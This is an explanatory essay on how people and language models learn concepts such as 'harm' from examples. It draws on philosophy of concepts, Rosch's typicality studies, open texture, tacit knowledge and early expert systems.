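# Learning the full meaning of human concepts from examples

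## What is it to learn a concept from examples?

Learning a concept from examples means working out, from a limited number of cases, which other cases belong with them. Children do this whenever they learn a new word. An adult points at a dog running past and says "dog", and the child must decide what else the word covers. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates the problem with a Dalmatian named Max. "Dog" might mean all dogs, but it might also mean all Dalmatians, all mammals, Max alone, anything spotted, anything that runs, the front half of a dog, or every dog except Labradors. Max fits all of these meanings, yet children of two or three often arrive at roughly the right one after a few examples.

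Between the ages of about one and two and a half, children also use words in odd ways, such as "dog" for a squirrel, "ball" for a balloon or "key" for a door (Ferreira, 2019). Ferreira sees this as a creative use of a small vocabulary. A child who calls a squirrel a dog may have no better word for it, so what a learner says is imperfect evidence of the concept they have.

Anyone who trains a machine by showing it cases faces a version of the problem a child faces in learning a concept from examples. Philosophers came to this problem through questions about meaning, psychologists through the study of childhood, and computer scientists because they needed programs that could handle cases their programmers had not listed. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have added the practical question of whether a machine can learn what people mean by words such as "harm" well enough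 to act on that meaning.

### Concepts, extensions and intensions

A concept is what a person or machine uses to decide which cases a word applies to and to draw inferences about them. Someone who has the concept of a cat can tell cats from other things and infer a good deal about an animal from hearing that it is a cat. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main candidates: a representation in the mind, an ability, and an abstract object such as a meaning. The definition above, based on use, is closest to the ability view, though it leaves open what in a brain or computer produces the ability.

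It helps to distinguish a concept from the information a person stores about the things it covers. People remember particular birds, know what a typical bird looks like, and have partial theories about why birds have wings. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they use different parts of this information on different occasions. Two people can therefore agree about which animals are birds while having rather different information about them.

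The extension of a concept is the set of all things, actual and possible, to which it applies. *Bayesian inference in word learning* (Perfors, 2014) gives the example of a child learning "dog", who has to find a set that includes Snoopy and Fido but not the neighbour's cat. The intension is the rule or condition that determines this set. Logicians usually define an extension relative to one state of the world, so for them "human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension, because the two phrases happen to apply to the same beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* uses this pair to explain the approach of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for whom the intensions differ because the two phrases would apply to different beings in some other state of the world.

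For studying learning, it is better to include possible things in a concept's extension, because a learner must be ready for cases that nobody has met yet. The extensions of "human" and "featherless biped" then differ if there could be a featherless biped that was not human. Even so, a rule is different from the set it picks out, since two rules can pick out the same set. Every possible equilateral triangle is equiangular, and vice versa, but one condition concerns sides and the other angles, and a pupil could know one without the other.

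A teacher can convey a concept in two ways, by stating a condition or by showing examples. The condition "a bachelor is an unmarried man" settles a great many cases, provided the pupil already understands "unmarried" and "man". But people cannot find such a condition for most everyday words. A parent who cannot define "dog" can still teach the word by showing examples, though the pupil then has to infer whatever the examples leave out.

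### What the full meaning could require

We can require more or less of a learner before we say it knows what a word means, depending on what we want to use the word for. We might ask only that the learner sort familiar cases correctly, or also that it sort unfamiliar ones, draw the right inferences from the label, and know why people make the distinction. These abilities often go together in people, so it is easy to assume that a learner with one of them has the rest.

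Suppose a program learns to identify harm from a few hundred short descriptions of acts, each marked "harm" or "no harm". The harmful acts are punches, burns and poisonings, and the harmless ones are meals, gifts and conversations. The program learns to mark all of these correctly, along with any number of new punches and gifts. It could do this with the rule "harm is damage to a body". But that rule counts a surgeon's incision as harm and misses the theft of a pensioner's savings. The program's accuracy on punches and gifts would not have revealed this fault.

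Even if we repair the list so that the program also sorts surgery and theft correctly, the program may still capture very little of what harm means. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Brandom (2008) imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". It lights up for speakers and cats, but not for microphones or dogs. A person with the wand can apply the word without error and still not know what they have learned about a thing by calling it grivey, because nothing follows from it. Brandom calls description "classification with consequences", and compares the wand to finding boxes in an attic with red, yellow and green stickers. The stickers sort the boxes, but they describe them only for someone who knows that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later.

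By this standard, a person who understands "harm" knows that if an act would harm someone, that is a reason not to do it, that whoever does it may owe an apology or compensation, and that the victim's consent can change these conclusions. The program with the repaired list knows none of this. Brandom goes further in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, arguing that nobody can have just one concept, because grasping a concept means knowing some of its links to others. To grasp "harm", a person would also need some grasp of injury, consent and blame.

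Brandom's account is demanding, but he allows others to call bare labels concepts as long as they do not assume that whoever applies the labels can also make the inferences. The distinction matters for machines however we use the word "concept". A filter that removes violent pictures can work with labels alone, but an assistant that plans a patient's care has to know what follows from the fact that a treatment would do harm.

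A learner may also need to know why people draw a distinction to tell where they draw it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lays out John McDowell's argument for this, which uses the word "chaste". An outsider has watched a community apply the word to many people and acts, but has no grasp of the sexual morality behind it. If the word's use depended on some purely factual feature, the outsider could spot that feature and predict how the community would use the word in new cases. McDowell held that the outsider could not make these predictions. Bernard Williams, who took up the argument, thought that an anthropologist would at least have to imagine caring about what the community cares about.

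McDowell was arguing against a theory in ethics that splits the meaning of such a word into a factual description, which alone determines what the word applies to, and an added attitude. His argument does not refute theories in which the evaluation helps determine what the word applies to. The premise of most interest for the study of learning is that the outsider would fail. This premise rests on what seems plausible about people, and a machine that had seen enough of the community's talk might prove it wrong.

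Philosophers call words like "chaste", "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they describe and evaluate at once. Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, observed that when such a concept applies, "this often provides someone with a reason for action". "Harm" works in much the same way in ordinary moral talk. Someone who knows that people use the word for things that make someone's life go worse can see that deleting a widow's only photographs of her husband is harm, even though it injures no one's body and takes nothing that could be sold. A learner without that knowledge has to rely on one of its examples being similar enough.

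### Choosing among hypotheses

We can make the child's task precise by treating each possible meaning as a hypothesis, and learning as a choice among the hypotheses that fit the labelled examples. After the adult has named Max, the child's hypotheses still include all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, spotted things, running things and many more. When the adult calls a sleeping poodle "dog", the child can rule out Dalmatians, spotted things and running things. When the adult says that the neighbour's cat is not a dog, the child can also rule out mammals and animals. "All dogs" still fits, but so do "all dogs except Labradors" and "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse", one of Xu and Tenenbaum's stranger candidates. Seeing a Labrador called "dog" would rule out "all dogs except Labradors", but not "all dogs except terriers". For many concepts, no finite number of examples leaves only one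 hypothesis.

Learning a concept from examples is difficult partly because ordinary concepts overlap. Max is a Dalmatian, a dog, a mammal and an animal, and English has a word for each, so a learner cannot assume that an animal with one name has no others. Even a child who considers only sensible meanings must choose between wider and narrower ones.

Examples alone don't determine which hypothesis a learner chooses, and inductive bias is whatever else makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the same examples. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Gordon and desJardins quote his 1980 definition and broaden it to include anything that affects which hypotheses a learner forms or selects. They divide biases into representational ones, which limit the hypotheses a learner can express, and procedural ones, which govern how it searches through them. A child who assumes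 that new words name whole objects will never seriously consider that "dog" might mean the front half of a dog. Similarly, a program that can draw only straight boundaries between classes can't find a curved one, however many examples it gets.

A learner needs a bias toward some concepts over others, because without one it would have no grounds for judging any case outside its examples. Its preferences need to match those of the people whose concept it is trying to learn. If teacher and pupil both find "all dogs" more natural than "all dogs except Labradors", a few examples are enough. If their preferences differ, they can agree on every example and still disagree about new cases.

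Whether two concepts that fit the same examples give different answers later depends on which new cases come up. A child who has learned "dog" from the animals in the local park will meet other spaniels and terriers there, which are new cases of the same kind. A wolf, a robot dog or a cartoon dog is a different kind of case. In machine learning, cases that differ in kind from those a system trained on are called out of distribution, where the distribution is the range of cases in the training data and how often each sort occurs. The usual way to test a program is to set aside some of the collected cases at random, train on the rest and check its answers on those set aside. This measures performance on new cases of the same kind, so if "damage to a body" and the ordinary concept of harm agree on nearly everything in the collection, a program that learned one will get nearly the same score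 as a program that learned the other.

Tests on different kinds of cases can also show that training has carried over. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, trained Claude on a small set of written conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Anthropic then tested Claude in situations where it faced a dilemma itself and could act using software tools. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, although the training conversations involved no tools. Claude had evidently learned something broader than how to word advice, but this result does not identify the rule it learned.

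### How a concept reaches a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of text through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of behaving. The developers then fine-tune it on demonstration data, which are examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer. They adjust the numbers so that the model's output becomes more like these examples. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the developers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from people, an automatic check, or another model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an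 early account of the company's method, describes a version in which an AI system used written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, with no human labels for harmlessness. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training, which accounts for a growing part of the progress in AI, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment.

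A model can learn a concept such as harm from use in text, from examples and from explicit statements. Use in text comes first and is by far the largest source. People write about harm in court judgments, novels, medical leaflets and quarrels, and the words around "harm" reveal much about what they count as harm and what they think follows from it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects this to an older idea in linguistics, that you can tell a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. The success of language models has made that idea more credible, though according to the entry it does not show that the models understand the words. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it expects Claude to use human concepts by default because human text plays such a large role in its training.

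Models get examples mostly in post-training. A demonstration shows one acceptable way to respond to one request. A score gives even less information, since it ranks an answer above or below others, usually without the reason. Both leave the model in a position like that of the child with Max, but the child may be meeting the word for the first time, whereas the model has already processed more text than any person could read. The model may only need examples to identify a concept it has already formed, which would take far fewer of them than building the concept from nothing.

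Explicit statements include dictionary definitions in the pretraining text, instructions from users, and the model specifications or constitutions in which developers set out how a model should behave. Sometimes these statements reach the model as examples. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses its constitution during training to generate example conversations and rankings of responses. A principle about harm may thus become a few thousand cases from which the model has to generalise.

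This affects whether machines can act on human values, because most words for those values are, like "harm", easy to illustrate and hard to define. Developers who want a model to avoid harm cannot list every case of it, and the model will work in situations they did not foresee. A child who calls a squirrel a dog is soon corrected, but an AI agent with access to a bank account or a hospital's records may act on a mistaken idea of harm before anyone notices the mistake, and its good record on familiar cases will have given people a reason to trust it. To help Claude generalise better to new situations, Anthropic's 2026 constitution explains the reasons behind its principles, where earlier versions listed standalone rules. This is close to McDowell's thought about the outsider. But the constitution also keeps a set of hard constraints, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons,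 as Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

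## Why can people not write complete definitions of the concepts they use?

A developer who cannot list every case of harm might hope to define it instead. A good definition would replace an endless list, because anyone could apply it to a case its writer had never imagined. Philosophers have looked for definitions like this since Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, he asks what makes all pious people and acts pious, and he does not want a list of examples for an answer.

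### The classical theory

Socrates' question assumes what philosophers now call the classical theory of concepts. On this theory, every concept built from simpler ones has a definition that gives necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept must meet it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets all of them must fall under the concept. If the theory is right, the same conditions explain how people learn a concept, how they judge what falls under it, and what makes those judgments correct.

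Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples, and merely possible cases count as much as actual ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* illustrates this with "square". "A closed plane figure with four sides" is too broad, because it includes other rectangles. "A red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow, because a square could be blue. The entry's final definition is "a four-sided regular figure", but it explains "regular" as having sides of the same length, which is also true of a rhombus. The definition works only if "regular" also requires equal angles. Mistakes like this are easy to fix in geometry because everyone agrees which figures are squares.

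A definition of a word like "knowledge" is harder to repair. The traditional definition is justified true belief. Nobody can know something false, or something they do not believe, and a lucky guess is not knowledge because the guesser has no justification. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief was true and justified, but few people would say that he knew it.

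Smith reasoned from a false belief about Jones, so we might add to the definition that knowledge must not rest on a falsehood. Alvin Goldman later discussed a case that seems to escape this repair. Henry is driving through a district where, unknown to him, people have put up dozens of fake barns. He happens to look at the only real one and thinks "that's a barn". He has not reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. Others think he does know, so they disagree about whether the case is even a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dozens of papers since Gettier's have failed to produce a satisfactory definition. Philosophers in this debate test each definition against their own ability to recognise knowledge, which they evidently have without the definition.

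Even "bachelor", the stock example of a concept with a definition, is hard to define completely. The usual definition is "unmarried man", but many speakers hesitate to apply the word to the Pope or to a man who has lived with the same partner for twenty years without marrying.

Philosophers have searched for definitions for more than two thousand years and agreed on few, a shortage sometimes called Plato's problem. Defenders of the classical theory reply that failing to state a definition does not show that none exists, and that scientists have not finished their work either. Critics answer that nearly all scientists accept relativity and evolution, while philosophers still disagree about whether being free requires being able to do otherwise. The record suggests that anyone who needs a definition of harm soon cannot count on getting one, though one may exist.

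### Games and family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to think that some words have no definition. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks what everything we call a game has in common, and tells the reader to look at actual games before insisting that there must be something. Many games have winners and losers, but patience does not, and neither does a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall. Chess takes skill, which plays no part in ring-a-ring o' roses. As we go from board games to card games to ball games, some common features disappear and others appear. Wittgenstein compared games to members of a family, who may share a nose with some relatives and a way of walking with others.

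His argument depends on our having considered every feature that all games might share, and someone may yet find one. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought he had. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This fits golf, since a golfer could carry the ball to the hole. But children playing ring-a-ring o' roses are not trying to overcome anything, so we can keep the definition only by denying that they are playing a game. His definition may describe a useful narrower concept, but it does not cover everything that people call games.

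Psychologists took up the question in the 1970s by asking ordinary speakers about their categories. If every member of a category meets the same conditions, it is unclear why some should seem better members than others. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) asked 209 students to rate how well 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories fitted their idea of the category, from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The students found the task sensible. When Rosch split them randomly into two halves, the average ratings of each half correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Averages over a hundred people can be this stable even when individuals differ, but individuals also agreed closely about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

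Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, then asked what makes an item typical. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, ranging from very typical to hardly typical, and had 400 students each list the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item. Two judges removed clearly false attributes and credited an attribute to other items when it was clearly true of them. Each attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. A chair therefore scored highly if most of what students wrote about chairs was also true of many other pieces of furniture.

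In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two there was none. The attribute that all fruit shared was "you eat it", which is equally true of bread. The more attributes an item shared with the rest of its category, though, the more typical people found it:

| Category | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
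|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These figures may explain why definitions seem so easy to write. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which have much in common, and so feels sure that all vehicles do. They run out of common features only when they consider sleds, blimps and elevators. Rosch and Mervis report that people remained convinced that common features existed even when they could not name one without a counterexample.

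The experiment covered only attributes that students could write down in ninety seconds, and the judges could not add new ones. If some complicated condition does unite all furniture, this method would probably have missed it. But people also disagree about what belongs in a category. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", then judged the same pairs again in a second session. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but disagreed about bookends. They also often changed their own answers about borderline items like this. If they all had a definition of furniture, it did not determine whether bookends are furniture.

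### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people store if they do not store definitions. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of a category's typical features, giving more weight to the more common ones, and classify a new case by how many of these features it has. No feature in the summary has to be true of every member of the category. A robin has most of the features of a typical bird and a penguin lacks several, so people are quicker to recognise the robin as a bird.

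Such typicality effects do not show that a concept lacks a definition. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate even numbers, and found that they considered 4 a better example than 106. "Even number" has a definition, and nobody who learned it at school doubts that 106 is even. Yet even people who had just agreed that every number is either even or not gave graded ratings. Some typicality effects must therefore come from how people recognise or recall examples, rather than from what makes something an example. The philosopher Georges Rey made a similar point about birds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes: looking like a bird is different from being one. The number result removes one argument against definitions, but it does not settle whether bookends are furniture.

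The prototype theory has trouble with combinations of concepts too. People think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, though neither pets nor fish typically are. There is no typical chair bought on a Wednesday, yet anyone who understands "chair" and "Wednesday" understands the phrase.

According to exemplar accounts, people remember particular cases instead of a summary. A new animal counts as a bird if it is more similar to the birds they remember than to the other animals they remember. These memories preserve information that an average would lose, such as the fact that small birds are more likely to sing than large ones. But both accounts rely on similarity, and any two things are similar in countless ways. Neither explains by itself why a bird's feathers should matter more than its distance from the Eiffel Tower.

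People also override similarity when they think about a case carefully. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about an animal that looked and behaved like a horse but had the insides of a cow, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was one. Keil also described a raccoon that had been dyed and operated on to look and smell like a skunk. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, and nine-year-olds were almost sure this was impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* presents these results as support for the view that concepts are small theories, or parts of them, and include beliefs about causes. The older children evidently had a rough theory of biology, in which parents and insides matter more than colour.

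If beliefs make a concept what it is, though, two people with different beliefs about animals may not have the same concept of a dog, and we can't easily say what they disagree about. Some defenders of this view accept that young children and adults have different concepts. Others divide a concept into a part that changes with a person's beliefs and a part that stays fixed, such as what the word refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the possibility that people use several kinds of structure, with prototypes for quick sorting and theories for considered judgment. That seems the most natural reading of the experiments, since a five-year-old and a zoologist can both tell at a glance that a robin is a bird. Having several kinds of structure would also make a definition harder to write, because we would first have to decide whether it should match people's quick sorting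 or their considered judgment.

### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that definitions would fail to settle some new cases even where everyone agrees about all the cases so far. He was arguing in 1945 against verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Suppose I say that there is a cat next door, and I go and look at it, stroke it and hear it purr. If the creature then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, I could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't determine which I should choose.

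Waismann gave other examples. I see my friend across the room, but as I go to shake his hand he vanishes, and a few seconds later he is back. Was that my friend, or an illusion? A substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but emits a new sort of radiation. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his reply to the objection that such things do not happen: "Quite so; but they might happen." Waismann called this feature of concepts *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts) in German, and it became "open texture" in English. A concept has open texture if, however carefully people have defined it, an unforeseen case could leave it unsettled whether the concept applies.

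Open texture differs from vagueness, which concerns borderline cases we already know about. "Tall" is vague because some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not, but we know where these cases lie, so we can agree to count a man as tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, an example from Shapiro and Roberts. A rule about hair could settle every borderline case of "bald" among the people we know of, but it would not tell us what to say about a person with two heads, only one of them with hair, a case that Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, borrow from another philosopher. We could add a clause for two-headed people, but only because someone has now thought of them.

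Waismann's explanation for why no list of clauses could ever be complete was that we can always add another detail to the description of a physical thing, so we can never check a concept against every combination of details. Another possible explanation is that definitions stay open because the words in them are open too. Imocrante and Zanetti object that this is circular, since it explains the open texture of some concepts by that of others. It does fail to explain where open texture comes from, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a longer definition in the same ordinary words would be complete.

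Philosophers have also questioned Waismann's cases. If a scientist examined the gigantic animal and found it to be closely related to ordinary cats, we might conclude that it had been a cat all along and that we had not known enough to say so. The vanishing friend may show only that I cannot be sure what I saw. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* similarly criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The word "mother" is a better case, because no fact seems to be missing. Until doctors could implant one woman's egg in another, speakers took it for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once these could be different women, people could know all the biology and still not know which was "the" mother.

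### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the idea of open texture to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but it is harder to say whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, since each resembles a car in some ways and not in others. Hart wrote that every general rule has "a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt".

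Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things, and traces the confusion to the English translation. Waismann's German phrase referred to the porosity of concepts, but "open texture" leaves out the word "concepts", so the term seemed to apply to other things, such as laws. The park example supports this distinction. Bicycles are closer to a case of vagueness, because anyone drafting the rule could have thought of them and written a clause about them. For someone drafting the rule in 1961, a delivery robot would have been closer to Waismann's gold example.

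Hart had another reason for thinking that rules leave some cases undecided, and it applies whether or not anyone foresaw the case. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and had cars in mind. They had not considered whether they would give up a little quiet so that children could drive electric toy cars there. Because they had not yet chosen, we cannot find their choice in a dictionary. Someone has to decide, and writing a better definition of "vehicle" beforehand would have forced them to decide sooner, when they knew less about what was at stake.

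### Where definitions work

Waismann made an exception for mathematics. He said that once we have given the three sides of a triangle, nothing remains to add. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, disagrees, because some mathematical concepts were open for a long time before anyone closed them. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra (solids with flat faces) since antiquity when Leonhard Euler proposed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces always equals two. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

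Some mathematicians said that Euler was wrong, and others said that a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron. In Shapiro's view, nothing in the earlier use of the word "polyhedron" made either side right. "Computable" had a similar history. In the 1930s, mathematicians had not settled whether a function counts as computable if working out its value would take more particles than the universe contains. They later adopted a precise definition that ignores such practical limits. Both concepts now seem closed, but mathematicians closed them by choosing among possible definitions in light of which theorems they wanted to prove.

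Outside mathematics, a definition can be good enough for a purpose without being complete. Lawyers replace "home" with "domicile", which they define in statutes. A chemist who defines gold by its atomic number will never need to worry about Waismann's radiation in ordinary work. A developer can give a filter a list of dangerous pathogens to block, and the list may work well for years, though it will miss a newly designed organism. These definitions replace the everyday concept with a narrower one that is easier to apply. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens in the cases that only one of the two concepts covers.

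### Three reasons why specification fails

People may be unable to specify a concept because it has no definition. If Wittgenstein was right about games, they have no single feature in common. Someone could join all the known kinds of game with "or" and call the result a definition, but Wittgenstein thought this was only playing with words. We also couldn't use such a list to decide whether a new activity is a game. To teach the word, we have to give examples and rely on the pupil to notice the resemblances that matter to us.

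In other cases a definition may exist but be unknown, or too long for anyone to write down. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew that gold is the element with 79 protons, and defenders of the classical theory can hope that a definition of "knowledge" will also be found. Length is a bigger obstacle for people than for machines. A rule with a million exceptions is useless in a handbook, but a large neural network might learn something close to it from examples, even if nobody could extract the rule from the network.

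Finally, people may not yet have settled how a concept applies to a particular case. Before egg donation, the woman who provided the egg was always the woman who gave birth. Past uses of the word "mother" would therefore not have shown which woman it applied to when these were two different people, even to a machine that had learned every use perfectly.

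## What do people know about their concepts that they cannot put into words?

People can often apply a concept correctly without being able to explain how. Suppose a guest checks his phone while his host is telling him about her divorce. Most people who share their customs would call him rude, but few could state a rule that correctly judges both this case and others in which a guest checks a phone. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people show it in their actions or judgments but have not fully stated it. Tacit knowledge makes definitions hard to write even when everyone agrees about the cases.

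### Applying a rule is a skill

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something must involve more than knowing stated rules. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first thinking of a rule and then following it. People can think of rules well or badly too, since a chess player may recall a maxim that does not suit the position. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, then choosing the right rule would require consulting another rule, and so on without end, so nobody could ever act intelligently. In an earlier lecture, Ryle imagined a clever player who teaches a stupid one every maxim he can think of, but the pupil still plays stupidly even though he can recite them all.

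The same thing happens with "rude". We can tell a child that interrupting is rude, but the child then has to distinguish an interruption from two friends finishing each other's sentences in excited agreement. We can add a rule about excited agreement, but the child still has to recognise it.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that the regress starts only if using knowledge means consulting it first. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob can turn it without first consulting that knowledge. They concluded that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way of doing it, though a person may know that fact only in a practical way. This may save the idea that skill is a kind of factual knowledge, but it does not help much with teaching, because a person who can describe the way only as "like this" still has to show the pupil examples.

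The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His main example was recognising a face. We can pick out a friend among thousands of people but usually cannot say how we do it. In Polanyi's account, we rely on the features of the face while attending to the whole, so we are aware of the nose and mouth mainly through what they contribute to how our friend looks.

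Polanyi considered the objection that witnesses can communicate their knowledge of a face after all, given the right equipment. Police officers can give a witness a large collection of pictures of noses, eyes and mouths, and the witness can assemble a good likeness from them. Polanyi answered that the witness must still match each remembered feature to a picture, and cannot say how they do that. The method gets a great deal of information from the witness, but by asking them to choose among examples.

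### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought people had used the word "tacit" for several different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separated them by what stops someone from putting the knowledge into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't. They may want to keep it secret, assume that everyone has it, or not realise that it matters. In the early 1970s Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Some did not know that the length of a particular wire mattered, so they neither asked about it nor mentioned it to others, but they could write it down once they found out.

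Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi worked out a rule for how sharply to turn a bicycle, at a given lean and speed, to keep it balanced, but no learner can use it because the bicycle falls over too quickly. Collins pointed out that on a small asteroid with hardly any gravity, a cyclist would fall slowly enough to follow written instructions. A fast enough machine could follow them on Earth.

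Collective tacit knowledge is part of a society's practices, and individuals acquire it by taking part in them. For example, cycling in traffic requires knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead", and those signals differ between cities and change over the years. Collins thought this kind of tacit knowledge was the hardest to give to a machine, because he could not see how a machine would learn it without living among people.

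A concept like "rude" involves all three. A host could tell a foreign visitor to take off his shoes at the door, but may not have thought of it. Hearing that a "thank you" was sarcastic takes an ear for pitch and timing, which is closer to cycling. But most of the concept is collective. In some places people now find it rude to telephone a friend without messaging first, although nobody decided this and their parents telephoned one another freely. "Fair" has less to do with the body. Children can say that equal shares are fair, but it takes them years among other people to learn when need, effort or having waited longest justifies an unequal share. Open texture will also leave some new cases unsettled, and in those cases nobody has hidden knowledge to extract.

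### How to sex a chick

We can easily overestimate how much knowledge cannot be put into words. Philosophers, for example, liked to cite professional chick sexers as experts who could not say how they did their work. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, when the two look almost identical. Sexers open the vent under the chick's tail and look at a tiny structure inside. After years of practice, they can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

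Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They consulted a man who had been sexing chicks for fifty years, and worked out where to look and which shapes to distinguish. They then showed 18 photographs, including many rare and difficult cases, to people who had never done the task. These novices got about 60 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. After reading brief instructions saying that the structure tends to be rounded in males and pointed or flat in females, they got 84 per cent right. A group of professionals averaged about 72 per cent on the same photographs.

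In Collins's terms, much of what the professionals knew was relational, and it took two psychologists and a cooperative expert to put it into words. But the novices could not have done the professionals' job. They had time to study still photographs, whereas a sexer must hold a struggling chick and decide in a few seconds. The psychologists were also fortunate that sexing chicks depends mostly on a single contrast in shape, since a concept like rudeness has no single feature to check.

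### Experts in interviews

Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to get specialists' knowledge out in much the same way. These programs applied many if-then rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote to recommend antibiotics, had several hundred. One rule was that if an organism was rod-shaped, did not hold a certain stain and grew without oxygen, there was some evidence that it was *Bacteroides*. The rules could work very well. In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best of the human prescribers.

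Obtaining the rules was slow because an engineer had to interview an expert, write down rules, test them on cases and go back to ask about the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the bottleneck of the whole enterprise. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck describe experts who agree with a rule and then add that anyone who has seen enough patients knows it isn't quite true. At that point, they wrote, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases". Socrates had the same trouble when he asked Euthyphro to define piety and Euthyphro answered with examples.

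Sometimes a program could find better rules than the expert had given. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from 290 diagnosed plants. On several hundred other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first in about 72 per cent of cases, and the program's rules did so in about 98 per cent. The diagnoses had captured more of the expert's knowledge than the interviews had.

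### Cyc

Expert systems also contained no knowledge outside their specialities. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to say that a medical program asked about a rusty car might diagnose measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that people don't bother to state, such as that a mother is older than her child and that nobody can be in two places at once. His staff wrote these assertions in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. They were trying to make relational tacit knowledge explicit on an enormous scale.

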